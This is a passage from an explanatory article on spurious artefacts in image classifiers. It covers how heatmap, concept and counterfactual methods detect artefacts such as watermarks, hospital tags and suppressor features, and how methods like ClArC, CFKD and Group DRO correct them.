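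They then trained simple classifiers on top of each model to distinguish 8 kinds of truck and 16 kinds of fish. For comparison, they included a network trained with labels. To break the link between artefact and class, they put a logo on every truck picture, and for the fish they kept only pictures with people and rebalanced the classes. Accuracy changed as follows:

| Model | Trucks | Trucks, all with logo | Fish | Fish, all with people |
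|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 75.6% |
| Trained with labels | 83.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 84.2% |

The truck result agrees well with the heatmaps, since only CLIP lost much accuracy. The fish result is harder to interpret because pictures with people may be more difficult, and even the network trained with labels lost 2 points on them. But Barlow Twins lost 7.5 points, which difficulty alone is unlikely to explain. Kauffmann and colleagues attribute the differences more to the training tasks than to the data. A person in the middle of a picture appears in most crops of it, and words written in it often help to find the right caption.

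PubMedCLIP is CLIP trained further on radiology images and their captions. Kauffmann and colleagues built a COVID-19 detector on it, with few cases to learn from, as in the early pandemic. They combined a large, older collection of chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), all without COVID-19, with a small GitHub collection of both positive and negative cases. The detector's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on positive and on negative cases, was 88.6%.

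That figure is less impressive than it sounds. The test set had 70 positive X-rays, all from GitHub, and 70 negative ones, of which 45 came from the NIH. A classifier that answered "COVID-19" for every GitHub X-ray and no others would have got all the positives and 45 of the 70 negatives right, for a balanced accuracy of 82.1%. The actual detector classified every NIH X-ray correctly but raised a false alarm for 40% of the negative GitHub X-rays. BiLRP suggested a reason. In the positive pairs that Kauffmann and colleagues show, the similarity came from text-like annotations on both X-rays. If the detector relies on such text, it will have trouble telling positive from negative cases within the GitHub collection. The breakdown by collection required knowing where each X-ray came from, whereas BiLRP needed neither this information nor a finished detector.

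*How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, a summary from BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where most of the researchers work, says that PubMedCLIP inherited its reliance on text from CLIP. It calls such widely used models a "single point of failure". Inheritance is plausible, but PubMedCLIP was also trained to match images with captions, so it may have learned or reinforced this reliance then. A hospital that builds on PubMedCLIP faces the same problem in either case.

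Bykov and colleagues give a clearer example of a model inheriting sensitivity to an artefact. They took DenseNet-161, one of the networks sensitive to Chinese characters, kept its ImageNet features fixed, and trained only a new final layer on a different dataset with 256 kinds of object. Some of the new class scores also responded to the characters. When they retrained the layer without the 0.5% of features most sensitive to the characters, the response was much weaker.

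## Do heatmaps show what a model learned, or only what stands out in an image?

People found the artefacts described so far by noticing something odd in an explanation and then checking it. We cannot tell from these cases how often a heatmap looks odd when the model is sound, or looks fine when the model is flawed. To measure this, researchers plant an artefact in the training data, confirm that one model relies on it and another does not, and compare the two models' explanations.

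### Looking for an artefact without knowing what it is

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, did this with X-rays of hands and knees and with photographs of dogs. They tied one of three artefacts to a single class: a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag marked children who had not reached puberty. To check whether a model relied on an artefact, they added it to pictures that the model had put in other classes and counted how often its answer switched to the artefact's class. They called a model spurious if its answer switched more than 85% of the time, and normal if it switched less than 10% of the time for every artefact.

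They tested four gradient-based heatmap methods, concept vectors, and rankings of training examples by influence. They compared heatmaps using a visual similarity index, where identical images score 1 and unrelated ones score close to 0. For a spurious model and a tagged picture, the ideal heatmap highlights only the tag. The table shows how closely the real heatmaps for tagged pictures resembled this ideal. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the picture, and Guided Backpropagation passes only positive signals back through the network.

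| Method | Hands, spurious model | Hands, normal model | Dogs, spurious model | Dogs, normal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The heatmaps highlighted the tag whether or not the model relied on it, and for the dogs there was hardly any difference between the two cases. Anyone who saw only the normal model's heatmaps could easily have concluded, wrongly, that it relied on the tag. With the blurred background, none of the four methods reliably revealed a spurious model.

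Concept vectors raised fewer false alarms. They revealed the tag and the stripes if the analyst tested for exactly those concepts, but they missed the blur even when the analyst tested for it. An analyst who tested only medically relevant concepts could not tell a spurious model from a normal one.

Adebayo and colleagues also considered a user who has only pictures without the artefact. For hand X-rays of this kind, the heatmaps of spurious and normal models had a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39 with three of the methods and 0.75 with Guided Backpropagation. The researchers conclude that the heatmaps would not alert the user. By their own rule of thumb, values between 0.2 and 0.4 mean weak similarity, so the heatmaps from those three methods did differ. But the user normally has only one model and nothing to compare it with, and a heatmap cannot highlight a tag that is not in the picture.

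*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a classifier that had learned to recognise sheep by an artificial patch and often mistook sheep without the patch for cows. Grad-CAM, which makes coarse heatmaps from the activations of a late layer, highlighted the sheep itself, but the reason for the mistake was visible only in the training pictures.

A heatmap can sometimes reveal a learned artefact even in images that don't contain it. In *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a network learned to associate a small white square in the top left corner with cars. On pictures without the square, the highest point of the Grad-CAM heatmap fell in that corner 92% of the time, compared with 56% for a plain gradient map. The square's fixed position probably helped, because the network could learn to check one place.

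To test how people respond to such explanations, Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 participants whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a model before. Some knew in advance which artefacts might be present. Those who did not gave a spurious classifier a median rating of 4 without an explanation and 3 with any of the explanations, so the explanations made them more cautious, but not enough to reject it. The influence rankings also lowered the rating of the normal classifier to 3. Among participants who knew about the artefacts, only those shown concept scores rejected the spurious classifier, with a median rating of 2.

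These results apply to image models and to the methods tested, which did not include LRP, LIME or SHAP. Checking a model is also hard for a user who has no tagged images. Someone who browses the heatmaps will come across an artefact that occurs in a fifth of a class's images.

### Information that people cannot see

An explanation may fail to alert people to a spurious model because it lacks the relevant information or because they cannot recognise it. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, separated these possibilities by replacing the human user with a classifier that predicts from an explanation whether the model behind it is spurious. For each artefact, they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal models on computer-generated shapes. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 models of each type and tested it on explanations from the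 other 30.

In theory, the lowest loss that such a classifier can reach is

loss = 1 − D

where D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure in bits of how far apart the explanations of the two kinds of model are. If both kinds produce the same range of explanations, D is 0 and the classifier can only guess. If their explanations never overlap, D is 1 and it need never be wrong. Real classifiers seldom reach this optimum, so Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy instead, with 50% as chance.

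The classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time on a set of flat shapes when given Integrated Gradients heatmaps, and about 99% to 100% of the time on a set of rendered 3D scenes. On the 3D scenes, it was almost as accurate for pictures that had no artefact and did not belong to the artefact's class, although a person would see no sign of a flaw in those heatmaps. Across the two sets, it was right 68% to 89% of the time when given rankings of training examples and 57% to 74% of the time when given extracted concepts.

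So the information was there, but the classifier had been trained on 140 models labelled as spurious or normal with respect to the same artefact. An auditor with a single suspect model has no such collection and would need to guess the artefact to build one.

Cardozo and colleagues also criticise the similarity index. In a toy version of the task, heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 and perfect ones scored 1. A high score from Adebayo and colleagues therefore means little by itself. The comparison between spurious and normal models is less affected, because both are scored with the same index.

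Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023), in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, reached a more favourable conclusion about some methods. They trained classifiers to detect an enlarged heart in chest X-rays and added one of three artefacts (a hospital tag, bright vertical lines or a dark slanted edge) to 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the positive cases. Their main measure was the share of the artefact's pixels that were among the 10% most highlighted pixels in the image. They also checked how much the heatmap changed when they added the artefact.

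SHAP and Attri-Net came closest to the ideal. The version of SHAP they used scores whole image patches, while Attri-Net is a classifier that first produces a heatmap and then bases its decision on it. SHAP was extremely good at finding the tag but struggled with the bright lines, probably because its patches fit a small tag better than a long thin line. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the artefacts about as strongly whether or not the training data contained them, consistent with the false alarms that Adebayo and colleagues found.

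This last result is harder to interpret because Sun and colleagues used only pictures for which adding the artefact flipped the prediction. They expected an ideal method to ignore the artefact if it had not appeared in the classifier's training data. But an artefact that flips the prediction has influenced the output, so a faithful heatmap should highlight it. They also examined only six methods and did not test whether people could use the heatmaps.

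### Suppressors: useful features that carry no information about the label

A heatmap can also highlight a feature correctly and still mislead the person who reads it. Suppose a classifier looks at a spot in a medical scan. The spot's brightness x₁ depends on the illness z, which is +1 for ill patients and −1 for healthy ones, but also on the exposure e of the scan. A blank corner of the scan has brightness x₂, which depends only on the exposure:

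x₁ = z + e, x₂ = e

If illness and exposure are unrelated, four kinds of scan are equally common:

| Patient and exposure | Spot x₁ | Corner x₂ | x₁ − x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill, exposure 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Healthy, exposure 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Ill, exposure 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Healthy, exposure 2 | 1 | 2 | −1 |

A spot brightness of 1 may belong to an ill patient or a healthy one, so the spot alone is not enough. The corner alone is useless because it looks the same in both groups. But subtracting the corner's brightness from the spot's (x₁ − x₂) always gives the right answer, so the best model has a weight of 1 on the spot and −1 on the corner. Statisticians call a feature like the corner a suppressor variable because the model uses it to remove a disturbance from another feature.

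Attribution methods give the corner substantial credit. The gradient is 1 for the spot and −1 for the corner. For the third scan, Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives 3 for the spot and −2 for the corner. Even conditional Shapley values give the spot and the corner 0.5 each for the first scan. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives similar results for a more general case with random noise. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) lists LIME, LRP, SHAP and counterfactual examples among the methods that can credit a suppressor.

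These attributions are faithful in the sense that the output does depend on the corner. If we set the corner of the fourth scan to 0, the score changes from −1 to 1 and the healthy patient gets the wrong diagnosis, so a deletion test would confirm the heatmap. But it would be wrong to conclude that the model has learned to associate bright corners with illness. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) distinguishes between a feature that influences the model's decision and one that is statistically related to the target. A search for artefacts needs to establish both the influence and the statistical relation.

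Haufe and colleagues give a realistic example in which a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Because normal blood pressure changes with age, a good model may use age to adjust the blood pressure reading. A doctor who knows that age is unrelated to the disease might see age in the explanation and reject a sound model. Removing age from the model would make it worse.

Telling a suppressor from an artefact is possible, but it requires the data as well as the model. The simplest check is whether the feature correlates with the label. In the scans, the corner does not. Wilming and colleagues describe a related method for linear models, which takes the covariance between each feature and the model's output. For the scans, this is 1 for the spot and 0 for the corner. The drawback is that a feature the model ignores can still covary with the output. Another check is to change the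 exposure instead of editing the corner. One more unit of exposure brightens both the spot and the corner, and the score stays the same.

### A watermark that every network highlighted

Suppressors show what can go wrong in principle. In February 2026, researchers published an experiment that tested how much heatmaps of ordinary photographs depend on what the network has learned. They took 9,600 pictures of cats and dogs and added a translucent light-coloured logo with some text to part of them. They then trained networks in three ways:

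- **confounded:** the watermark is on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats;
- **balanced:** it is on half of the dogs and half of the cats;
- **no watermark:** the training pictures are all unmarked.

For each of these, they trained five small convolutional networks, a standard design for images, on each of five random splits of the data.

The confounded networks clearly used the watermark. Their AUC for telling dogs from cats was 0.923 on test pictures with the same imbalance but only 0.790 on balanced ones. When the watermark appeared in random places instead of always at the top, the AUC fell from 0.918 to 0.793. The balanced networks did about equally well on all the test sets.

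The researchers then made heatmaps for the same test pictures with and without the watermark. They measured the relative importance of the marked area as

R = (average |a| over the watermark's pixels) / (average |a| over all pixels)

where |a| is the size of a pixel's attribution, regardless of its sign. An R of 2 means that a watermark pixel gets twice as much importance as an average pixel. If heatmaps mainly reflect what the network learned, R should be high for the confounded networks and much lower for the others.

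The results below are for cat pictures with the watermark at the top. Deconvolution is a forerunner of Guided Backpropagation, and Gradient SHAP uses gradients to approximate Shapley values. LRP-ε and LRP-αβ are two versions of LRP, and LRP-αβ treats positive and negative contributions separately.

| Method | Confounded | Balanced | No watermark in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 |
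| Integrated Gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 |
| LRP-ε | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 |

In every row, the networks trained without watermarks gave the watermark the most importance. R was close to 1 throughout on the unmarked versions of the pictures. For cats and dogs combined, the presence of the watermark in the test picture explained 45% to 67% of the variance in R, depending on the method, while whether the training was confounded or balanced explained only 2% to 3%.

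The researchers also ran a simple edge filter over the same pictures. It marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no trained network. Its R was 1.79 for the marked cats, in the same range as most of the heatmaps. The researchers conclude that the heatmaps mainly reflect salience, meaning how much something stands out in the picture.

To see which kind of salience matters, they reversed the colour code so that dark pixels had high numbers and light pixels low ones, which left the picture and its edges unchanged. New networks trained on these numbers performed about as well and relied on the watermark just as much. But for Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε, the watermark now lowered R instead of raising it. Integrated Gradients showed the same reversal for the confounded and balanced networks. Only Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still gave the watermark extra importance.

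The formula for Integrated Gradients suggests why, because it multiplies each gradient by the pixel's distance from the baseline. For example, a picture could have two pixels, one on the watermark with a value of 0.9 and one beside it with a value of 0.3, and a model could score the picture by their average, 0.6. With a baseline of zero, the attributions are 0.45 and 0.15. In the reversed code the pixels are 0.1 and 0.7, so the model computes 1 minus their average to get the same score. The attributions become −0.05 and −0.35. The watermark's share of the total importance drops from 75% to 12.5%, although neither the picture nor the model's behaviour has changed.

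The same thing happened with brightness across the whole picture. The researchers used 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles, and in the confounded version they darkened half of the animal pictures and lightened half of the vehicle pictures. The resulting networks relied heavily on lightness, and their AUC fell from 0.968 to 0.643 on balanced pictures. But with four of the five methods, the importance given to lightness depended mostly on how bright the test picture was, regardless of how the network was trained. The fifth, deconvolution, gave extra importance to the altered lightness only for the confounded networks.

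### How far the salience result reaches

These findings weaken the common argument that a network relies on an artefact because its heatmaps highlight it. Delzer and Bender, for instance, show heatmaps from a network that distinguished smiling from unsmiling faces. Every picture had a watermark whose transparency depended on the label. The heatmaps highlight the watermark, which Delzer and Bender take as a sign that the network exploits it. They may well be right, but a network that had learned nothing from the watermark might have produced similar heatmaps. Salience could also help explain why the garbage-truck watermark in ImageNet looked so important in heatmaps yet had little effect on accuracy.

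The evidence that the classifier relied on the horse tag is stronger. Removing the tag or pasting it in changed the classifier's answers, and the tagged pictures formed separate groups only in the heatmaps of the model that relied on the tag.

The figure of 2% to 3% probably understates the effect of training on heatmaps of marked pictures, because it also covers the unmarked half of the test pictures, which have no watermark to highlight. The published averages and standard errors imply that, among marked pictures alone, the difference between confounded and balanced training accounts for roughly a tenth to a fifth of the variance. LRP-αβ is at the upper end, and was the only method for which the researchers could see a clear difference between confounded and balanced networks. All five methods gave the watermark more importance on average after confounded training. Training therefore does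 affect the heatmaps, but the effect is too small to recognise in one heatmap from one network.

Taking absolute values may also hide part of the effect. Suppose two watermark pixels each get +3 in a confounded network, where both count towards "dog", but get +3 and −3 in a balanced one, where they cancel out. The signed totals are 6 and 0, but the absolute totals are both 6. A user might notice this difference in the red and blue areas of a signed heatmap.

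The high values for networks that had never seen a watermark are not necessarily wrong either. In the experiment with randomly placed watermarks, these networks had an AUC of 0.897 on unmarked pictures and 0.850 on balanced ones, so the unfamiliar watermark did disturb their output. A faithful heatmap should show this disturbance, but it would not be evidence that the network had learned a false rule, which is what a person checking for artefacts wants to know.

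Finally, the experiment used only one type of network and each method's default settings. Other settings might do better, though a user who does not know the right answer has no obvious way to choose them. All five methods send signals or gradients back through the network. The experiment did not include methods that hide parts of the picture and measure how the output changes, such as LIME or the version of SHAP that did well on the chest X-rays.

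*Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) offers some evidence that training matters more than the watermark experiment suggests. Its networks distinguished horses from zebras, and the share of training pictures with a watermark varied from network to network. The test pictures were the same for every network and all had the watermark, so any difference in the heatmaps had to come from the networks. LRP ranked the watermark against 11 other parts of the picture, and the watermark's rank changed with the share of training pictures that had it.

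However, the rank was a poor guide to how serious the problem was. Once the share passed 25%, the rank moved only from about 2.3 to 1.5, while the difference in accuracy between marked and clean pictures grew from 3.6 to 50 percentage points. At that point, the network called every marked picture a zebra and every clean one a horse.

Comparing several models on the same pictures is a way to control for salience, because a bright object is equally bright for all of them. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) compare three models: the one under examination, a second trained for the same task on balanced data, and a third trained to predict the attribute that may serve as a shortcut, such as a patient's sex. They divide each picture into regions, rank the regions by each model's average attribution, and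 take each region's median rank over all test pictures. If the examined model's ranking is closer to the attribute model's than the balanced model's ranking is, this suggests that the examined model uses the shortcut.

On photographs of faces, chest X-rays and brain scans, the correlations between these rankings changed with how strongly the attribute and the label were associated in the training data. The method can also find shortcuts that people cannot see. But it requires labels for the suspected attribute and enough balanced data to train the comparison models, so it cannot search for an artefact that nobody has thought of.

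Another option is to measure the effect on the output directly. Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Hide and Seek*, start from a concept described in words, such as "smiling". A model that links pictures and text finds 50 pictures that match the concept and the patches where it appears. The method then hides those patches and records

effect = M(x) − M(x̃)

where M is the examined model's probability for a class, x is the original picture and x̃ is the picture with the concept hidden. The average over the pictures, adjusted for how much the effect varies, gives the concept's overall importance. If a model ignores a bright watermark, hiding it should change little, however much it stands out.

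Tokas and colleagues compared this with the concept-vector method of Kim and colleagues. Their reference was to hide concepts, using human outlines for faces and automatically generated outlines for other scenes. The rank correlation between concept-vector scores and the reference was only 0.19 to 0.32 for faces and 0.03 to 0.12 for the other scenes, and their own method agreed with the reference better. This comparison favours their method because the reference also relies on hiding concepts, a problem they acknowledge and ran another experiment to address. Hiding also does not solve the problem of suppressors. Covering the blank corner of the scan still changes the score, even though the corner has nothing to do with the illness.

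## Can training be corrected once an artefact has been found?

Hiding a watermark can show that a model relies on it, but doesn't change the model. The simplest correction is to delete the affected pictures and retrain. Anders and colleagues point out that this also discards the useful features in those pictures, which does most harm when data are scarce, and that retraining a large model may cost too much. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to use explanations to change the loss, the network or the data.

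A correction also tests the diagnosis. If a network relies on a tag, a correction aimed only at the tag should raise accuracy on pictures where the tag and the label disagree. Accuracy on those pictures should hardly change if the network never used the tag.

### A penalty on marked pixels

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, put the correction into the loss. For each training picture n, a person sets Aₙᵢ to 1 for every pixel i that should not matter and to 0 for the rest. Training then minimises

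L = −Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ · Σₙ Σᵢ (Aₙᵢ · ∂/∂xₙᵢ Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ · Σⱼ θⱼ²

where yₙₖ is 1 for the right class k and 0 otherwise, ŷₙₖ is the predicted probability, and θ stands for the model's parameters. The first term penalises wrong answers, the second penalises large gradients at the marked pixels, and the third keeps the parameters small.

For a tagged horse, the gradient of the horse score with respect to the tag is 6, so a gradient penalty on the score itself would add 36λ₁ to the loss. The model f = 8·shape also gives a tagged horse 8 points and an empty picture none, but it incurs no penalty. If the training data contain only these two kinds of picture, the ordinary loss is the same for both models, and the penalty favours the one that detects horses.

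Ross and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits. They put a small grey square in a random corner of each picture. The square's shade depended on the digit in the training data but was random in the test data. Their network got 99.6% of the training digits right and 55% of the test digits. When they marked the squares as irrelevant, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the level the same network reached on digits without squares.

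This is good evidence that the squares caused the errors, but it is not quite conclusive by itself. Ross and colleagues mention that a penalty on all gradients can also improve a network's performance on new data. Applying the same penalty to a different region of equal size would rule out that explanation.

In another experiment, two rules were equally valid: the four corner pixels had the same colour, or the three pixels at the top middle had different colours. The network learned the corner rule every time. When the researchers penalised it for using the corners, it switched to the other rule. This took about 1,000 marked pictures, or 50 if every training step included some of them.

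The penalty's strength is hard to choose, because a model that relies on the artefact will score better on validation data that also contains it. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms of the loss are about equally large. If the penalty is much stronger than that, the network does no better than guessing.

Another version of the method is for cases where nobody knows which pixels to mark. It trains a model, marks the pixels with the largest gradients, trains a second model with those pixels penalised, and repeats the process. An expert then picks the model with the most sensible explanation. On the digits, the second model recovered normal accuracy, although a later one began to use the squares again in some cases.

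Anders and colleagues are cautious about all such penalties because other researchers have shown that a model can be altered to produce almost any heatmap without changing its predictions. Training could therefore lower the penalty without removing the model's reliance on the artefact, so a cleaner heatmap after correction is weak evidence that the reliance is gone. Accuracy on pictures without the usual correlation between artefact and class is a better test.

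### Removing a concept from the activations

Marking pixels is laborious, and it cannot describe an artefact that has no location, such as a brighter exposure. Anders and colleagues introduced Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC), which only needs labels showing which pictures contain the artefact. It uses these labels to compute a concept vector v.

The projective version of ClArC inserts a step after one layer of the network that replaces the activations a with

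a′ = a − v(vᵀa) + v(vᵀz)

where v has length 1 and z is the average activation for pictures without the artefact. This sets the artefact to the same normal level in every picture and leaves all directions at right angles to v alone. If a layer held only shape and tag, with v = (0, 1) and z = (1, 0), a tagged horse (1, 1) would become an untagged horse (1, 0).

The horse model gives an untagged horse 2 points. If it answers "horse" only above 4 points, it will now miss every horse, because the projection has removed the tag without making the model any better at recognising horses. Training the later layers further can repair this. Delzer and Bender explain that the earlier layers must stay fixed, since they might otherwise encode the tag in a new direction that the projection misses. An augmentative version instead adds the artefact to every picture's activations, so that its presence no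 longer distinguishes the classes, and then trains the later layers further.

A third version, Right Reason ClArC, leaves the activations alone and adds a penalty to the loss:

L = L_class + λ · (∇h(a) · v)²

The expression in brackets is the sensitivity that Kim and colleagues use to test concepts. Developers can switch this penalty off for individual classes, whereas a projection affects all of them. This matters when a concept is an artefact for one class but legitimate for another. For example, a watermark's text is irrelevant to cartons, but text is a reasonable cue for a book jacket, so projecting it out would make book jackets harder to recognise.

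All three versions depend on an accurate vector. For example, if v = (0.6, 0.8), which mixes shape with tag, the projection turns the tagged horse into (0.52, 0.36), removing almost half the shape and leaving about a third of the tag. Analysts compute the vector from pictures of a single class to avoid such mixtures.

The weights of a linear classifier, the original choice for v, can also include suppressors. Delzer and Bender usually got better results with

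v = cov(a, q) / var(q)

where q is 1 for pictures with the artefact and 0 for the others. This is close to the covariance check that separated the spot from the blank corner in the medical scans.

### Generating the missing pictures

Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) corrects the data instead. For each training picture, a generative model makes a small, realistic change that flips the classifier's prediction. A teacher, ideally a human expert, then judges whether the correct label has changed too. If it has not, the changed picture is called a "false" counterfactual, and the method adds it to the training data with the original label. The classifier then trains on the enlarged dataset, and the process can be repeated.

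For the horse model with its threshold of 4, the nearest counterfactual to a tagged horse is the same horse without the tag. The teacher still labels this picture "horse", and it joins the data with that label. When the method starts from an empty picture, it adds a tag, and the tagged picture joins the data with the label "no horse". The original data had no untagged horses and no tagged pictures without a horse.

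*Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (2023) applied the idea to microscope images of ovarian follicles, the small structures in which egg cells mature. The classifier had to distinguish primordial follicles from growing ones. Growing follicles have more granulosa cells and are usually larger, but size is not a valid criterion. Removing the extra cells gives a true counterfactual because the follicle is then primordial, whereas shrinking the follicle without removing them would give a false one.

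Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, argue that counterfactuals can reveal artefacts that heatmaps miss, such as a change of size or colour, or the absence of a feature. They also propose a way to choose between corrected models without unbiased validation data:

feedback accuracy = accepted counterfactuals / all counterfactuals

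The teacher computes this measure on the validation pictures. A high value means the classifier changes its answer mostly when the right answer changes. The measure is less reliable if the teacher makes mistakes or the generated pictures are poor.

### Corrections that use group labels

Two well-known methods need no explanation of the model. Both divide the data into groups by class and artefact, for example horses with tags, horses without tags, other pictures with tags and other pictures without.

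Group Distributionally Robust Optimization (Group DRO) minimises the loss of the worst-off group instead of the average loss:

min over θ of max over g of (1/n_g) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where the sum covers the n_g examples of group g. A tag detector does badly on this measure even if only 2% of horses lack a tag. In practice, the algorithm gives more weight to groups with high losses and keeps the parameters small, so that the network does not simply memorise the few examples in a small group.

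Last-layer reweighting, or Deep Feature Reweighting, retrains only the network's final layer, using equal numbers of pictures from every group. It assumes that the network already computes the proper features but gives too much weight to the artefact. The size of the smallest group limits how many pictures the method can use. With either method, someone must already know what the artefact is and which pictures contain it.

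### A comparison with very few counterexamples

In April 2026, Delzer and Bender published a study that compared these two methods with CFKD and with the projection and penalty versions of ClArC. It used five datasets:

- squares that are dark or bright, where the brightness of the background goes with the label;
- smiling and unsmiling faces, where the opacity of a watermark goes with the label;
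- blond and non-blond people, where gender goes with the label;
- tissue with and without breast cancer metastases (Camelyon17), where the colour cast of two hospitals goes with the label;
- primordial and growing follicles, where size goes with the label.

The first four datasets each had two versions, with 800 training and 200 validation pictures per version. In the symmetric version, the misleading feature matched the label in 98% of each class, leaving two small groups of 8 training and 2 validation pictures each. In the asymmetric version, one class was split evenly and the other 98:2, leaving one small group. The follicle dataset was unchanged, with 1,507 pictures and at least 93 training pictures per group.

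For each dataset, every correction started from the same network. Before correction, the network for symmetric squares had an accuracy of 97.5% on the validation set, but only 51.1% on a balanced test set and 1.8% in its worst group. The table shows worst-group test accuracy (%) when the methods that need group labels were given the true labels.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | CFKD | ClArC penalty | ClArC projection | Group DRO | Last-layer reweighting |
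|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 1.8 | 88.3 | 53.6 | 37.3 | 50.3 | 4.8 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 12.0 | 78.0 | 81.0 | 63.0 | 58.8 | 50.0 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 7.3 | 51.2 | 32.6 | 27.6 | 4.8 | 34.1 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 1.0 | 84.4 | 65.4 | 14.3 | 42.7 | 1.5 |
| Blond, symmetric | 38.2 | 52.1 | 55.8 | 38.8 | 39.4 | 35.8 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 40.6 | 67.9 | 66.1 | 55.8 | 43.0 | 41.8 |
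| Camelyon17, symmetric | 9.2 | 45.9 | 68.7 | 62.6 | 53.9 | 23.0 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 42.1 | 36.2 | 54.9 | 65.3 | 75.6 | 60.5 |
| Follicles | 48.1 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 70.8 |
| Mean | 22.3 | 63.4 | 60.5 | 47.9 | 48.4 | 35.8 |

An explanation-based method came first on seven of the nine datasets, but the projection did no better on average than Group DRO. The explanation-based methods lead more clearly on average accuracy over the four groups, the measure Delzer and Bender used to choose their models. On that measure, CFKD came first on six datasets and averaged 84.1% over all nine, compared with 78.9% for the ClArC penalty, 75.2% for the projection, 71.3% for Group DRO, 68.8% for last-layer reweighting and 64.7% without correction.

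Some of this lead may come from the study's design. Bender helped develop CFKD, and both researchers worked on the 2025 paper about it. The teacher was a network trained on a balanced version of the data, rather than a person. A human teacher would have had to judge about 4,000 counterfactuals per dataset, four for each picture.

Last-layer reweighting was at a disadvantage because it was mostly retrained on 32 pictures that the network had already memorised, which left almost no error to correct. Its developers recommend using fresh pictures. It did best on the follicles, where it had 372 pictures. Both methods that don't use explanations had done well in earlier studies with hundreds of examples in the small groups. The results therefore favour explanation-based methods when counterexamples are very scarce, but they are weak evidence about larger datasets.

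A successful correction supports a diagnosis much more than a failed one counts against it, as CFKD's failure on asymmetric Camelyon17 shows. With CFKD, worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%, and Delzer and Bender could not find the cause, since the generated tissue looked plausible to them. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy to 75.6%, so the network had probably relied on the colour cast, but someone who tried only CFKD might have concluded that the cast was harmless.

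### Group labels and the choice of a model

True group labels are rarely available in practice, so Delzer and Bender repeated the comparison with labels from SpRAy. These labels were almost perfect for the squares. In the symmetric smiling dataset, SpRAy assigned 30 unsmiling faces to the group with a bold watermark, but only 6 belonged there. It produced no usable labels for either version of the blond dataset.

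Even the usable labels took a lot of manual work, because standard clustering algorithms almost always failed and the researchers had to draw the clusters by hand on two-dimensional maps. They knew which feature they were looking for, and doubt that someone without this knowledge would have found the same clusters. On the follicles, the ClArC penalty gave an average group accuracy of 68.8% with SpRAy's labels and 79.8% with true labels, compared with 72.5% for the uncorrected network.

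Choosing between corrected models was just as difficult. If a group has two validation pictures, its accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and one changed answer moves the average over four groups by 12.5 percentage points. About a quarter of models that guess on both pictures would score 100% on that group.

This was a particular problem for the ClArC methods, which have many settings to try. On the asymmetric blond dataset, validation accuracy was highest with the projection after the first layer, but test accuracy was highest with it after the sixth. On the symmetric smiling dataset with SpRAy's labels, the selected penalty model did poorly, although another of the 20 best candidates would have done about as well as the model chosen with true labels. Group DRO has fewer settings, which probably made its results more consistent.

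### Shortcuts in medical data

Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, combine detection and correction in a cycle. Their method finds suspicious groups of pictures or internal features, and an expert judges them. The method then computes a concept vector for the artefact, corrects the model and tests it again. They applied it to skin photographs, endoscopy images, chest X-rays and electrocardiograms.

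The concept vector also helps to find more affected pictures. The method ranks all pictures by vᵀa, people check the highest-ranked ones, and the new labels improve the vector. Pahde and colleagues used this method to find rulers in skin photographs and pacemakers in X-rays that earlier labelling had missed. Detection depended strongly on the layer. In one network, the AUC for finding pacemakers was 0.70 at an early layer and 0.98 at a later one.

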